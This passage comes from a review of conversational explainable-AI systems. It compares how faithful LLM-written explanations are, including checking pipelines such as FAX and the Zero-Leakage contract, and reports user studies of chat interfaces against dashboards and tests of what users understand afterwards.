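The Explainability Assistant follows a stricter rule, which Barbu and colleagues call the Zero-Leakage contract. The language model never receives the output of any tool, and fixed templates display the results. The original motive was to protect privacy by keeping patient records and computed results on the system's own server. The outside company that runs the language model receives only the user's messages, the earlier function calls and the function specifications. The contract also prevents the language model from misreporting a SHAP value, because the model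 never receives one.

For the same reason, the model can't interpret an explanation. If a doctor sees an attribution of 0.2 and asks whether that is a lot, the model can't identify the number she means. If a counterfactual required a patient to become ten years younger, the model couldn't point out that this is useless as advice. One participant in Barbu and colleagues' user study noticed that when she asked for the most important factor, the Assistant tended to return a ranked table instead of a direct answer.

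The contract doesn't cover text that the language model writes alongside its function calls or instead of them. People can also mistake the source of a result, even when it is reported accurately. When asked to describe the classifier, one participant gave the name of the language model that ran the chat, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite.

### Filtering false statements out of the training data

Another approach is to train the language model to make fewer false statements. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Conversational Explanations* with EMCEE, a system that answers free-form questions about an explanation the user is already looking at, without running tools during the conversation. The explanations are for image classifiers and come from LIME, SHAP, integrated gradients and Grad-CAM, which produces a heat map of the image regions that most affected the prediction.

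Only 60 human conversations of this kind existed, too few for training, so EMCEE learned from conversations that it had generated itself. It started as LLaVA-1.5, a model that handles both images and text. Each round of training had three steps:

1. The model writes 2,000 conversations about explanations. A repetition penalty makes it less likely to reuse words from earlier conversations.
2. A second, smaller model, the hallucination detector, reads each answer and removes those it classifies as false.
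3. The model trains on what is left, and the next round starts from the improved version.

Zhang and colleagues ran five rounds. They trained the detector on 1,500 sentences about machine learning and explanation methods, half true and half false. One false example was that LIME can only explain models designed to work with it. The detector classified 79.5% of new sentences correctly, so it let some false answers through and threw away some good ones. Removing it still made EMCEE's answers overlap less with those of a human expert, by 10.7% on one standard measure of shared wording and 15.3% on another. Removing either of the other two parts caused a smaller loss.

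Shared wording is a poor guide to truth, so three annotators also rated a sample of real answers as correct or incorrect:

| Type of question | LLaVA-1.5 | EMCEE |
|---|---|---|
| General questions about machine learning | 70% | 83% |
| Questions about the explanation shown | 77% | 87% |
| Extended questions, such as comparisons between methods | 70% | 80% |

The sample had only 30 answers per system, so the overall difference amounts to about three answers.

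The answers came from a study with 60 participants, none of whom had worked on research in explainable AI. A third talked to EMCEE, a third to the original LLaVA-1.5, and a third spent 15 minutes reading the explanations alone. Before and after, participants looked at explanations from three image classifiers that had made identical predictions and chose the classifier they thought would be most accurate on new images. Averaged over the four explanation methods, the share of correct choices rose from 46% to 67% with EMCEE, from 46% to 54% with LLaVA-1.5, and from 45% to 47% with reading alone. The EMCEE group also trusted the explanations more afterward, though about one in six of the sampled answers was wrong.

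These gains have little to do with faithfulness as this section defines it. The detector checks general statements about methods, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't check whether an answer fits the explanation on the screen. An answer that says "the heat map highlights the dog's ears" could pass even if the heat map highlights the grass. The choice task also doesn't test whether the explanations match the classifiers. Zhang and colleagues picked images for which the more accurate classifiers had more reasonable-looking explanations, because they knew that more accurate classifiers don't always have them.

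### Checking the text against the output

Software can check a reply against the tool's output before the user sees it. He and Martens (2026) built such a check in *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* for short texts that explain one prediction through its four most important SHAP values. One language model, the narrator, writes the text. A second model records the rank and value the text gives each feature, and whether the text says the feature raised or lowered the prediction. Ordinary code lists any mismatches between this record and the SHAP table, and the narrator rewrites the text.

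He and Martens tested this on 100 texts about five small datasets on exam results, football awards, credit, diabetes and strokes. They deliberately started with the worst of four batches, in which about 30 texts contained an error. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 in both roles, the number of faulty texts fell to 6 after one rewrite and 3 after two. With DeepSeek-V3.2, a weaker model, 14 remained because the feedback identified wrong values without correcting them. When an additional agent supplied the corrections, 5 remained.

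Adding a coherence agent to make the text flow better undid most of this progress. With Claude, 25 to 28 texts were still faulty after two rewrites. The agent suggested grouping similar features together, which broke the ranking, or reversing an effect so that it made more sense.

The narrator sometimes reversed the direction of an effect on its own. For one student, the SHAP table showed that a *lack* of family support had raised the predicted chance of passing, but the text said it had lowered it. This is probably the worst kind of error for an explanation system, because a surprising effect may be the first sign that a classifier has learned something wrong, and reversing the effect hides that sign.

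The remaining count of 3 depends on the checker. Some flagged texts were arguably correct but used words such as "slightly" and "minor", which made the intended ranking hard to extract. He and Martens inspected the flagged texts by hand but not those that passed, so the results leave out any errors the checker missed. They relied on earlier work in which a similar checker had passed no faulty text. They also assumed that the SHAP table describes the classifier correctly.

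### Checking the claims against the model

*Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption. Its system, FAX, drafts an explanation in the usual way and then splits it into claims. For each doubtful claim, it plans up to three tests in which it edits the input and reruns the classifier. If the draft says that a low income caused a refusal, FAX can raise the income and check whether the classifier still refuses. A claim can come from SHAP's output, but FAX relies on the classifier's behaviour to confirm it. FAX removes or rewrites claims that fail, and omits or hedges those it can't settle.

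Kim and colleagues tested FAX mainly on models that play Crafter, an open-world game about gathering materials, making tools and fighting monsters. These models choose an action in each situation, much as a classifier chooses a label. One looked for diamonds, one hoarded items and one avoided attacking monsters, so general knowledge of the game couldn't explain all three. To score an explanation, the researchers had a language model use it to make five predictions about what the game-playing model would do in slightly different situations, then ran that model to see how many came true.

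| Method | Predictions that came true | Fluency (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Dashboard of raw tool outputs | 20% | 0.26 |
| Language model without tools | 14% | 0.99 |
| Language model with tools, no checking | 17% | 0.99 |
| The same, told to reflect on its draft | 18% | 0.96 |
| FAX | 46% | 0.97 |

Giving the model access to tools or asking it to reconsider its draft barely improved on guessing from general knowledge. Only the tests on the player made a clear difference. Fluency was nearly the same for every method that used a language model, so a reader couldn't have used it to tell better explanations from worse.

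Part of the advantage may come from the scoring, which closely resembles FAX's own tests. If an explanation reports a few edits FAX has just tried, predictions based on it will be easy to get right. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this, and that they didn't give a rival method as many extra runs of the model. The evaluation had no human participants. FAX used about 38,700 tokens per question, compared with 14,900 for the version without checking.

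If FAX's tests check only the final decision, they can miss a feature's influence. For example, if a smaller income lowered the probability of approval without changing the label, the tests would reject the claim that income mattered. Tests of a classifier should therefore record the probability too.

The results were different on the three tables from TalkToModel's evaluation, where a language model with no access to the classifier outscored both TalkToModel and FAX. An explanation scored well if it let a language model predict whether an edit would raise or lower the classifier's probability, and guessing would score 0.50. TalkToModel scored 0.65, FAX 0.70, and the model without access 0.74. That model could guess, for example, that high glucose raises the risk of diabetes, which the classifier had also learned. When Kim and colleagues removed the most important feature from each table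 and retrained the classifiers, its score fell to 0.68 according to their text, or 0.60 according to their results table, while FAX scored 0.71.

That finding affects much of the research on conversational explanation, which relies on the same few datasets about diabetes, credit and reoffending. On such data, an answer based on general knowledge can be right about the classifier without using any information from it. The risk of error is greatest when a classifier has learned something odd, because general knowledge is then misleading.

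### Is a satisfied user a good check?

As a less demanding safeguard, ECHO lets users rerun it until they are satisfied with the answer. Nguyen and colleagues object that any plausible answer will satisfy users. This objection is strongest when the classifier's reasoning is flawed, because the correct explanation may then sound implausible.

ECHO's approach has some merit, because a person can spot a reply that ignores the question or contradicts the previous one, and someone who knows the data can follow up with a test. But the ratings that Feustel and colleagues collected support the objection for lay users. Laypeople saw no significant difference in correctness between the templates and the language model, and they preferred the language model's answers even for SHAP, where experts found the most errors.

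Repeated attempts could even make matters worse. Suppose the classifier really does favour students without family support, and the language model reports this correctly 80% of the time and "corrects" it to common sense the other 20%. A user who takes the first answer has a 20% chance of being misled. A user who always accepts the common-sense answer, but accepts the surprising one only half the time and otherwise tries again, ends up misled with probability

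$$\frac{0.2}{0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.5} = \frac{1}{3}.$$

If she never accepts the surprising answer, she will keep trying until she gets the false one. It would be better for her to use a what-if query to get the same student's prediction with family support added, because the classifier's output won't depend on what she expected to hear.

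## Do people find answers faster and more correctly than with a dashboard?

The best evidence that chat beats a dashboard comes from the user study of TalkToModel. Slack and colleagues found that people answered questions about a diabetes classifier about twice as fast in chat, and got far more of them right. It is much less clear whether chat would keep this advantage over a better dashboard than the one in the study, or on questions that people think of themselves.

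### TalkToModel against a dashboard

Slack and colleagues recruited 45 healthcare workers, including doctors, pharmacists, dentists and medical scribes, through Prolific, a website that supplies paid research participants. All but two had no experience with machine learning or had only read about it online. A second group of 13 people had graduate-level training in machine learning. Everyone used both TalkToModel and explainerdashboard to examine the same classifier.

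The test had two blocks of five questions, which covered similar ideas with different numbers. Each participant used TalkToModel for one block and the dashboard for the other, after a tutorial on each. Slack and colleagues randomised the order of the questions, blocks and interfaces. One block asked for:

- the three most important features for predictions on people older than 30 with a BMI above 35
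- the rank of age among the features for patient 188
- the number of people wrongly predicted to have diabetes
- the predicted probability of diabetes for patient 293 if their BMI fell by five
- whether glucose mattered more than age for patient 49

The answers were multiple choice, and one option was always "Could not determine".

| | Dashboard | TalkToModel |
|---|---|---|
| Healthcare workers: questions answered | 74.7% | 86.2% |
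| Healthcare workers: correct, of those answered | 66.1% | 91.8% |
| Healthcare workers: correct, of all questions | 49% | 79% |
| Machine-learning group: questions answered | 73.8% | 93.9% |
| Machine-learning group: correct, of those answered | 62.5% | 100% |
| Machine-learning group: correct, of all questions | 46% | 94% |

Slack and colleagues report accuracy only for the questions people answered, so an interface could score well if people gave up on the hard ones. Multiplying the share of questions answered by the accuracy gives the share of all questions that people got right. For healthcare workers, that is 0.862 × 0.918, or about 79%, with TalkToModel, and 0.747 × 0.661, or about 49%, with the dashboard.

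Across both groups, the median time from seeing a question to submitting an answer was 76.3 seconds with TalkToModel and 158.8 seconds with the dashboard. These times were for short, separate lookups. In the loan study by He and colleagues, where people used explanations to help them make decisions, chat users took longer over the whole task, averaging 45 to 62 minutes compared with 34 for dashboard users.

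Training in machine learning didn't help people use the dashboard. The 13 specialists answered slightly fewer questions correctly with it than the healthcare workers did, so their trouble was probably finding the right screen rather than understanding what it showed. They rated their confidence on each question about the same with both interfaces, although with the dashboard they gave a wrong answer or none more than half the time.

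More than 80% of each group said that TalkToModel was easier and faster than the dashboard. 73% of the healthcare workers, but only 7 of the 13 specialists, said they would be more likely to use it than the dashboard in the future. One specialist would "almost always rather look at the data myself" than get an answer within seconds.

### Global answers to local questions

Two questions about the most important features for a single patient accounted for nearly half of the wrong answers on the dashboard. The dashboard opens on the global feature importances. To answer a question about one patient, the user has to find the local explanations, select the right patient and rank the features there. A user who stopped at the first screen would name the most important features across all patients instead of those for the patient in question.

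Slack and colleagues' percentages imply that healthcare workers gave 57 wrong answers on the dashboard, 27 of them to these two questions. If all 27 had been right, the dashboard's score would have risen from 49% to 61%. A clearer screen for single patients could therefore have closed about two-fifths of the gap with TalkToModel, or somewhat more if it had also helped people who gave up.

In October 2026, Barbu and colleagues found what looks like the same mix-up in a study that matched the two interfaces more closely. The Explainability Assistant and explainerdashboard both gave access to the same decision tree for heart disease, with the same SHAP values, counterfactuals and what-if queries. But the study was tiny, because Barbu and colleagues recruited only ten people with healthcare backgrounds and excluded five whose questionnaires showed signs of AI misuse or other cheating for the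 €25 payment. The remaining five included a radiotherapist, a final-year medical student and master's students in public health and physiotherapy.

| Question | In chat | On the dashboard |
|---|---|---|
| What does the model predict for this patient? | 5 of 5 correct | 5 of 5 correct |
| What happens if one feature changes? | 5 of 5 correct | 5 of 5 correct |
| Which feature contributed most for this patient? | 4 of 5 gave the top local feature | 5 of 5 gave the top global feature |
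| Describe the model (chat) or the data (dashboard) | 4 of 5 correct | 2 of 5 gave a substantial answer |
| What else would change the prediction? | 5 of 5 gave a substantial answer | 4 of 5 gave a substantial answer |

When a user asks in chat which feature matters most for a patient, the system calls a function that returns only that patient's attributions, so the user has no global ranking to confuse them with. The dashboard shows global and local charts in neighbouring panels, and the user has to work out which one applies. All five participants named thalassemia status, the top feature for the model as a whole.

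This result fits the errors in the TalkToModel study, but it is weak evidence on its own. Four people did better in chat on this question and nobody did better on the dashboard. If the interfaces were equally good, all four would do better on the same interface one time in eight. The participants also answered about patient 39 in chat and patient 55 on the dashboard, so a difference between the patients could have contributed to the result. Slack and colleagues avoided this problem by swapping the question blocks between interfaces.

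The participants' comments also suggest that some of them may have known which chart to use but been unsure what its first bar meant. One wrote "thal = 3.0" and added that the average of the population should probably not count, since it was the starting point. A global ranking contains no value of 3.0, so this person was probably looking at the patient's own SHAP chart, which starts from the average prediction. Another participant wondered whether the answer was thalassemia or the "average of population". This is hard to check because Barbu and colleagues name the correct local feature for patient 39 but not for patient 55.

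### Mistaking the chat model for the classifier

The chat interface led to an error of its own. When asked about the model, one of the five participants named Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the language model behind the chat, instead of the decision tree. The mistake is understandable because the language model writes the text on the screen, while the decision tree runs inside functions that the user never sees.

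The mistake matters because the two models differ in how reliable they are and why. The decision tree correctly classified 80% of the 60 patients in its test data, and it missed a quarter of those who had heart disease. Someone who thinks Gemini made the predictions can't use these figures sensibly. They might also assume that the predictions take into account anything they mention in the chat, but the tree uses only 13 features.

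Barbu and colleagues recommend making the language model and the classifier visibly separate in the interface. Users can't confuse the two on a dashboard, because it has no language model. One case among five people is almost no evidence of how common this mistake is, but a developer can easily test for it by asking users what made the prediction.

The mistake also didn't make chat worse overall than the dashboard at describing the system. The dashboard's version of the question asked about the data instead of the model, and two participants couldn't find the information while a third gave only a partial answer.

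The participants rated chat higher for ease of use, clarity and how well they felt they understood the system, each by a median of two points on a five-point scale. The median difference was zero for trust and willingness to use the interface again. The participant with the most clinical experience gave the two interfaces the same rating on every item.

### Why TalkToModel did worse in a later study

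Nguyen and colleagues went back to the diabetes data to compare TalkToModel with a version that used SIMXAI as its conversational layer but kept the same classifier and explanation tools. Thirty lay people from Prolific used both versions in random order and answered nine multiple-choice questions with each.

| | TalkToModel | With SIMXAI |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, of questions answered | 59.0% | 92.1% |
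| Correct, if "unable to answer" counts as wrong | 53.3% | 84.1% |
| Wrong answers, all participants together | 100 | 19 |
| Turns per correct answer | 2.70 | 1.32 |
| Average time in the chat | 7.4 minutes | 5.8 minutes |

In Slack and colleagues' study, TalkToModel had scored 91.8% with healthcare workers by the first measure. The most likely reason for the drop is that Nguyen and colleagues included follow-up questions. Slack and colleagues' questions each named the patients and features concerned, so they made sense alone. In the later study, a participant might be asked about raising a patient's glucose to a certain value, and then about changing "it" to another value. TalkToModel can look back through a conversation, but it doesn't always resolve such references correctly. In one case, it changed a patient's BMI instead of the glucose level.

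The parser also makes mistakes on follow-ups that do name the feature. Krjutškov and colleagues, who adapted TalkToModel before building the Explainability Assistant, describe a user who asked for the predictions for people younger than 30, and then for those younger than 40. The parser produced the right age filter but added another one, for fewer than 40 pregnancies. That filter would be harmless, since it wouldn't exclude anyone, but a filter for a BMI below 40 would have changed the answer. Krjutškov and colleagues report that the parser often invented filters.

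Lay users may also have phrased their questions in ways the parser hadn't learned. Samimi, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2025) built on TalkToModel in *Visual-Conversational Interface for Evidence-Based Explanation of Diabetes Risk Prediction* and found that TalkToModel could at best handle questions similar to its training examples. For other questions, it returned an irrelevant answer or a message that it hadn't understood.

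Participants chose "unable to answer" 24 times with each version, so TalkToModel's extra failures were nearly all wrong answers that people didn't realise were wrong. This also makes TalkToModel's apparent success at interpreting nearly every message in its first study less reassuring, because its parser produces a valid program even when it misinterprets the question.

In both studies, the choice of questions probably favored the team's own system. Each team wrote its own test, and each team's system scored about 92% on it. This needn't be bad faith, since designers naturally think of the questions they built their system to answer. The case for conversation depends heavily on follow-up questions, and TalkToModel's lower score is probably the better guide to performance on those. The earlier comparison with the dashboard mostly tested whether typing a complete question is easier than clicking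 through tabs.

Nguyen and colleagues didn't include a dashboard, so their study can't show that SIMXAI beats one. The two studies together don't show this either. TalkToModel's 59% on the later questions is lower than the 66% that healthcare workers scored with the dashboard on the earlier ones, and the two studies used different questions and participants.

Other changes to a chat system may make little difference to users. Spitzer, Celis and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Through the Deep Glasses*, asked eleven people at an industrial company to compare two chat designs for a model that forecasts costs. One design put all the explanation results into the language model's prompt in advance, and the other let the language model fetch them through function calls. Average satisfaction was 66.4% for the first design and 66.6% for the second. The researchers had no reference answers to check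 the replies against, so they could not tell whether one design was more accurate.

### Finding an answer on the screen

In the studies of TalkToModel, SIMXAI and the Explainability Assistant, participants answered the questions with the interface open, so these tasks mainly measure retrieval. For example, to report how many people were wrongly predicted to have diabetes, a participant has to get the interface to display the number and then copy it down. A person could do this perfectly without learning anything about how the classifier works. Retrieval is still worth measuring, because a nurse has to find the reasons for a patient's risk score before using them.

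The set-up does favour chat, though. The researchers gave participants a complete, clearly worded question, which chat users could enter almost word for word, while dashboard users had to translate it into a tab, a patient number and a setting. In ordinary work, nobody supplies the question. For users who don't know what to ask, TalkToModel has a button that inserts a random sample question from a category they pick. The published results don't show how people would have done if they had started with only a vague worry about a patient.

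Some of the questions may also have put dashboard users at a disadvantage. None of explainerdashboard's default tabs obviously calculates feature importances for a subgroup, such as people over 30 with a BMI above 35, although Slack and colleagues say every question was easy to answer with either interface. Six of the ten questions asked people to rank or compare features. The dashboard ranks them with SHAP, while TalkToModel picks LIME or SHAP separately for each case, and the two methods can give different rankings. Unless the answer key allowed for this, someone could read the dashboard correctly and still be marked wrong.

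A better dashboard might close much of the gap. It could keep the global charts on a separate page, let the user choose a patient once for all the tabs, and label each tab with the question it answers, such as "Why this prediction for this patient?" Participants in the heart-disease study suggested adding plain explanations of abbreviations, normal ranges beside the input boxes, a button to restore the patient's original values, and a clearer signal when a change alters the prediction.

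Some evidence suggests that clinicians can work well with a dashboard made for them. *Directive Explanations for Monitoring the Risk of Diabetes Onset* (2023) describes healthcare staff trying one that shows a patient's risk of diabetes. Most liked changing a value and seeing the risk change, and one pointed out that this could show patients how lower blood sugar would affect their risk. But participants had trouble with a chart called "Risk Recovery", and some who didn't understand it also didn't trust it. The study didn't compare the dashboard with chat, so it doesn't show how much of the gap between them good design would close.

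An experiment could also separate the benefit of conversation from that of plain-language questions and answers. *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues, 2026) proposes comparing a conversational assistant with one that offers prepared questions and answers. If people did equally well with both, a good list of questions beside each chart might be enough for many uses, without the risk of a parser misunderstanding the user.

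Other obstacles affect both kinds of interface. A participant from Estonia told Barbu and colleagues that family doctors there can't get one of the model's inputs, the number of major blood vessels visible in an X-ray examination. Easier access to the explanation doesn't help a doctor who can't supply that input. Estonian doctors also measure cholesterol in different units from those on the screen.

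### Chat beside the charts

Barbu and colleagues interviewed three people, who all wanted a tool that combined chat with a dashboard. One suggested a chat panel inside the dashboard, and another wanted dashboard elements inside the chat. The third valued both and thought a dashboard suited a professional setting better because it shows the user's expertise. Two of the three missed features of ChatGPT and similar products, such as a list of earlier questions that they could edit and resend.

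*Show Me How* (2025) describes one such combination, an application for patients at risk of heart disease. Patients can adjust their health measurements on interactive charts and ask a chatbot about the results. The chatbot suggests "ice-breaker" questions, which the designers added after feedback from an earlier study. Such suggestions help people who don't know what to ask, and steer users towards questions the system can answer.

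Samimi and colleagues built a combined interface for healthcare professionals who assess the risk of diabetes. Their first version was mainly a chat that brought up charts on request. After two nurses commented on it in a design session, the team kept the patient's record and a chart on the screen, with the chat to the right. The nurses approved this version in a second session. The team also addressed TalkToModel's trouble with unfamiliar wording. If a question resembles one that TalkToModel can handle, its parser translates it as before. Otherwise the question goes to Claude Haiku, Anthropic's language model, with the last three exchanges, the patient's values and the data in the current chart. Users therefore get a reply to almost any question, but Claude answers from its general knowledge and the data it receives, without running a new calculation on the classifier.

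Thirty healthcare professionals, 23 of them nurses, tried the system, and 29 said the chat made the explanations easier to interpret. Twenty said its text clarified the charts. The average rating for understandability was 3.77 out of 5 for the first task, which centred on the patient record, and 4.05 for the last, which centred on the chat. The chat may not have caused the increase, because by then people had practised with the whole system, and the tasks differed.

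Samimi and colleagues had no group that used the charts without the chat, and they collected participants' own ratings and comments instead of testing them on questions with right answers. They also excluded people who asked far fewer questions than the others or asked unrelated ones. This is a sensible precaution with paid online participants, but it could have removed people who saw no use for the chat. Barbu and colleagues cite the study as evidence that people without machine-learning expertise prefer chat to dashboards, but they note elsewhere in the same paper that the study didn't compare the two.

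For each important feature, one chart shows an "AI-observed range" next to the range from medical guidelines, and 17 of the 30 participants said that the overlap increased their trust. The AI-observed range is the middle half of the feature's values among people with the same predicted label. Samimi and colleagues also tried a wider range, but chose the middle half partly because it matched the medical ranges well, so some of the agreement that reassured participants came from the designers' choice. The range also doesn't show how the classifier uses the feature, because even a feature that the classifier ignores has a middle half of values.

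Neither Barbu and colleagues nor Samimi and colleagues compared a tool that combines chat and charts with either one alone. Its advantage may also change with practice. Two of Samimi and colleagues' participants suggested that clinicians might no longer need the chat once they were familiar with the charts. If so, a one-session study will overstate how much chat helps daily users.

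## Do people understand the model better once the conversation is over?

Participants in the tests of TalkToModel, SIMXAI and the Explainability Assistant could look up their answers, so their scores measure how well they retrieved information and don't show whether they understood the classifier. A bank adviser who understands the classifier can close the chat, read the next applicant's file and say roughly what the classifier will decide and why.

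Researchers sometimes use the word "understanding" for retrieval too. Nguyen and colleagues set out to test whether SIMXAI gives people "a better understanding of the machine learning model", but their questions tested retrieval.

For some jobs, looking up answers is enough. A nurse who has the system beside her all day can ask it again. But people only ask about a prediction if something makes them suspicious, and they need some idea of how the model normally behaves to notice that a prediction looks odd. This requires objective understanding, meaning knowledge of the model as measured by questions with right answers. Researchers measure it by testing what people can still do when they no longer have access to the conversation.

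### How to test what people have learned

In one common test, participants see a new applicant's details and predict what the classifier will decide. Scores on this test can be misleadingly high. If the classifier approves 90% of applicants, someone who always answers "approved" will be right 90% of the time, so the test needs a balanced set of cases. Intuition can also raise scores, since nearly everyone would guess that a high income helps, and the classifier has probably learned the same thing. Testing participants before they see the explanations measures how well they predict from intuition alone.

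Another test, which EMCEE's users also took, asks people to choose the best of several models using only the models' explanations. With image classifiers, the right choice is usually the model whose explanations highlight the animal rather than the background. Someone choosing between products might need this skill, but a person could score well by learning only the rule "prefer highlights on the animal", without knowing much else about the models.

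In the most demanding test, people must identify the kinds of input the model tends to get wrong. Users need similar knowledge to decide whether to overrule a prediction. This test is also harder to set up, because the researchers must know the model's weaknesses themselves.

All three tests measure what people can do with their knowledge. Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-based XAI Systems*, call this functional understanding and distinguish it from structural understanding, knowledge of how the system works inside. A loan adviser could predict most refusals from a few rules of thumb without knowing whether the classifier is a decision tree or a neural network. *Investigating Co-Constructive Behavior of Large Language Models in Explanation Dialogues* (2025) makes a similar distinction between comprehension and "enabledness". Participants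 in that study answered questionnaires on both after talking to a language model about general topics rather than a classifier.

### Human experts behind the chat window

Zhang, Yang and Li (2023), in *May I Ask a Follow-up Question?*, wanted to test whether conversation helps before anyone built a chatbot for it. They used a Wizard-of-Oz design, in which participants believe they are chatting with a program but a person types the replies. Here, experts in machine learning and explanation methods typed them.

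The 120 participants were students and staff at a university in Singapore, in subjects such as accountancy, psychology and biology. None had worked on research in explainable AI. Each participant saw either LIME or Grad-CAM explanations of image classifiers. Half of them then discussed an example with an expert. The other half spent 15 minutes, the average length of a conversation, reading the same explanation and the text that came with it.

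Everyone took the same model-selection test before and after this session. The test had five images, each with explanations from three classifiers that had given the image the same label. The classifiers' accuracies were 84.1%, 71.6% and 56.5%.

| Explanation and session | Right choices before | Right choices after |
|---|---|---|
| LIME, conversation | 38% | 53% |
| LIME, reading | 37% | 40% |
| Grad-CAM, conversation | 82% | 92% |
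| Grad-CAM, reading | 81% | 79% |

With both methods, the people who had a conversation improved by 12 percentage points more than the readers, or a little over half a question out of five. The difference was statistically significant and, at about 0.6 of a standard deviation (a measure of how much scores vary from person to person), fairly large for a 15-minute session. Guessing would give 33%, so the people who saw LIME explanations started barely above chance, and they still chose wrongly almost half the time after talking to an expert.

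Zhang and colleagues also report gains in acceptance, trust and collaboration. Their measure of collaboration is the model-selection task itself, so this isn't a separate finding. Participants rated acceptance and trust on a seven-point scale. After a conversation, trust in the explanations rose by about 0.8 points, and people rated the explanations as more useful and easier to use. Readers' trust hardly changed with LIME and rose by 0.2 points with Grad-CAM. Their ratings fell on five of the six measures of acceptance, perhaps because another 15 minutes with an explanation they couldn't follow was frustrating.

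People rated their own understanding about 1.3 points higher after a conversation, but these ratings are a poor measure of what they knew. At the start, people who saw Grad-CAM explanations made more than twice as many right choices as people who saw LIME explanations, yet both groups rated their understanding at a little over 4 out of 7.

The transcripts show that the experts had to clear up misunderstandings about the explanation tools. Several participants thought Grad-CAM's heatmaps showed real heat and wondered how a photograph could record an animal's temperature. One asked, "So a heat sensor is not required?" Others thought LIME was the part of the system that recognised the animal. Only 16 of the participants' 397 questions were about how to read the diagram. Most were about basic ideas in machine learning, or what explanation methods are and how they work.

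The experts often found that they could not have anticipated the questions. This is a strong argument for conversation, since a fixed text can only address the confusions its author thought of. The argument is weaker once someone has collected the questions, because an author who knows about the heat sensor confusion can add a sentence saying that the colours stand for importance. The readers in this study had no such sentence and got less information than the people who talked to an expert, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of conversation from that of the extra answers.

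The study is good evidence that well-informed replies to follow-up questions help people use explanations. Participants thought they were talking to a program, so the gains probably didn't come from respect for a human expert. But because the replies came from human experts, the study can't show that a language model would give equally well-informed ones. An expert asked about heat sensors recognises the misunderstanding behind the question, while a weak language model might answer as if the sensors existed. However, the experts answered from their own knowledge without running explanation tools, which software could do during the conversation.

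Zhang and colleagues later gave this kind of test to people who had talked to EMCEE. Participants' scores rose by 16 points with LIME and 12 with Grad-CAM, about as much as after conversations with the human experts. But only five people tried each combination of system and explanation method.

In both studies, the researchers chose images where the better classifiers had more sensible-looking explanations, so the gains may be smaller in ordinary use.

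### The same answers, chosen or listed

Mindlin and colleagues gave both groups the same answers so that neither had more information. Their classifier, a random forest, predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. One group read all the answers at once in a report. The other group clicked on questions from a list, and the answers appeared one by one in a chat window.

The questions covered which attributes mattered most and least, how strong each one was, and what would change or preserve the prediction. People could also ask about a single attribute, such as what would happen if only someone's investment outcome changed. Nobody typed a question, and no language model took part. The comparison therefore tests the effect of choosing one's own questions, which is only one part of a free conversation.

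The experiment had three phases:

1. **Initial test.** Participants predicted the income class of a set of people from intuition alone.
2. **Learning.** They saw altered versions of these people. For each one, they made a prediction, saw the model's prediction and studied the explanations in the report or the chat window. They then predicted the result for a further altered version.
3. **Final test.** They went back to the people from the initial test and predicted what the model would say, without any explanations.

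Mindlin and colleagues recruited 200 people online and analysed the results of 107, of whom 53 had used the chat window and 54 the report. The two groups' initial scores didn't differ significantly. In the final test, the chat-window group did better, with a Mann-Whitney U of 1,003. This statistic comes from comparing every person in one group with every person in the other. Dividing it by the number of pairs gives an effect size that is easier to interpret:

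$$\frac{1003}{53 \times 54} \approx 0.35$$

The person who had used the chat window scored higher than the person who had read the report in about 65% of the pairs, counting ties as half. For normally distributed scores, that is an advantage of about 0.5 standard deviations. The reported p-value of 0.004 matches a one-sided test. A two-sided test would give about 0.008, which is still good evidence of a difference.

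The chat-window users learned more, but the groups did not differ significantly in their predictions during the learning phase, in how well they thought they understood the model, or in their confidence.

A difference appeared in the final test but not during learning, possibly because the learning phase was easier. Participants had just seen the model's prediction for a nearly identical person, so they could often get the next case right without learning a general pattern. In the final test, they had to remember more. Mindlin and colleagues note that people who had read the report often kept their initial predictions. Their final scores also correlated with their initial ones (0.43, where 1 is a perfect correlation). Many of them may have skimmed the report and kept using their own ideas about who earns a high income.

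The large number of exclusions makes the result less secure. Most of the rules were routine, such as removing people who failed the attention checks or finished suspiciously fast. But Mindlin and colleagues also added a column of random values called "Work Life Balance", which the explanations always listed as the least important attribute, and excluded anyone who gave it as a reason for a choice in the final test. People should have learned from the explanations to ignore that column, so this rule removed some of those who had learned least. If one interface led more people to make this mistake than the other, excluding them would have distorted the comparison.

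Mindlin and colleagues then compared the 15 chat-window users who had improved most with 15 who hadn't improved at all. The successful users asked more questions, especially about the effect of changing a single attribute. They typically began by asking which attributes mattered most, while the others more often went straight to single attributes and stopped sooner. This doesn't prove that the order of questions matters, because keen participants probably both ask more and learn more. Both groups rated the answers about single attributes as the least useful, even though the successful users had relied on them heavily, so a developer who removed the lowest-rated explanations might remove some of the best ones.

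The result also comes from a data set that the researchers chose because it was easy to learn. In a preliminary study, 80 computer science students worked with diabetes data and struggled with the medical terms, which some looked up online or guessed. All the features were numbers, and the students found it hard to remember thresholds that varied from case to case. Mindlin and colleagues therefore switched to the income data, where most attributes are familiar categories such as occupation. Conversation may be much less helpful for remembering a model whose behaviour depends on many numerical cut-offs.

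### A chat assistant against a page of answers

Kruschel and colleagues compared a real language model with a strong alternative, a fixed page of questions and answers. One group could question an assistant, built on an OpenAI model, that could call functions to query the prediction model. The other group had the fixed page, which the researchers had written from common questions in earlier trials and the topics the assistant was meant to cover. Both groups saw the same plots of how each feature contributed to a prediction.

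The study used a regression model, not a classifier. It predicted hourly bicycle rentals, on a scale from 0 to 1,000, from features such as temperature, wind and time of day. Kruschel and colleagues deliberately made the model worse by training it on a small part of the data. This raised its average error from about 80 rentals to about 130 and produced implausible patterns, such as higher predicted demand in strong winds. They could then find where it was weak by comparing it with a model trained on all the data.

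The 42 participants had at least a year of work experience in jobs that involved making decisions, such as marketing or operations. They first practised on 16 cases with feedback and either the assistant or the fixed page. The model predicted half of these cases badly. Participants then made predictions for new cases without feedback or assistance. Finally, they answered eight multiple-choice questions about how the model behaves and eight about where it makes large errors.

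| Measure | Baseline | Chat assistant | Fixed page | Advantage of chat, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model understanding (share correct) | 0.20 (guessing) | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.15 |
| Error identification (share correct) | 0.17 (guessing) | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| Average prediction error (lower is better) | 120.6 (model alone) | 100.7 | 97.9 | −0.14 |

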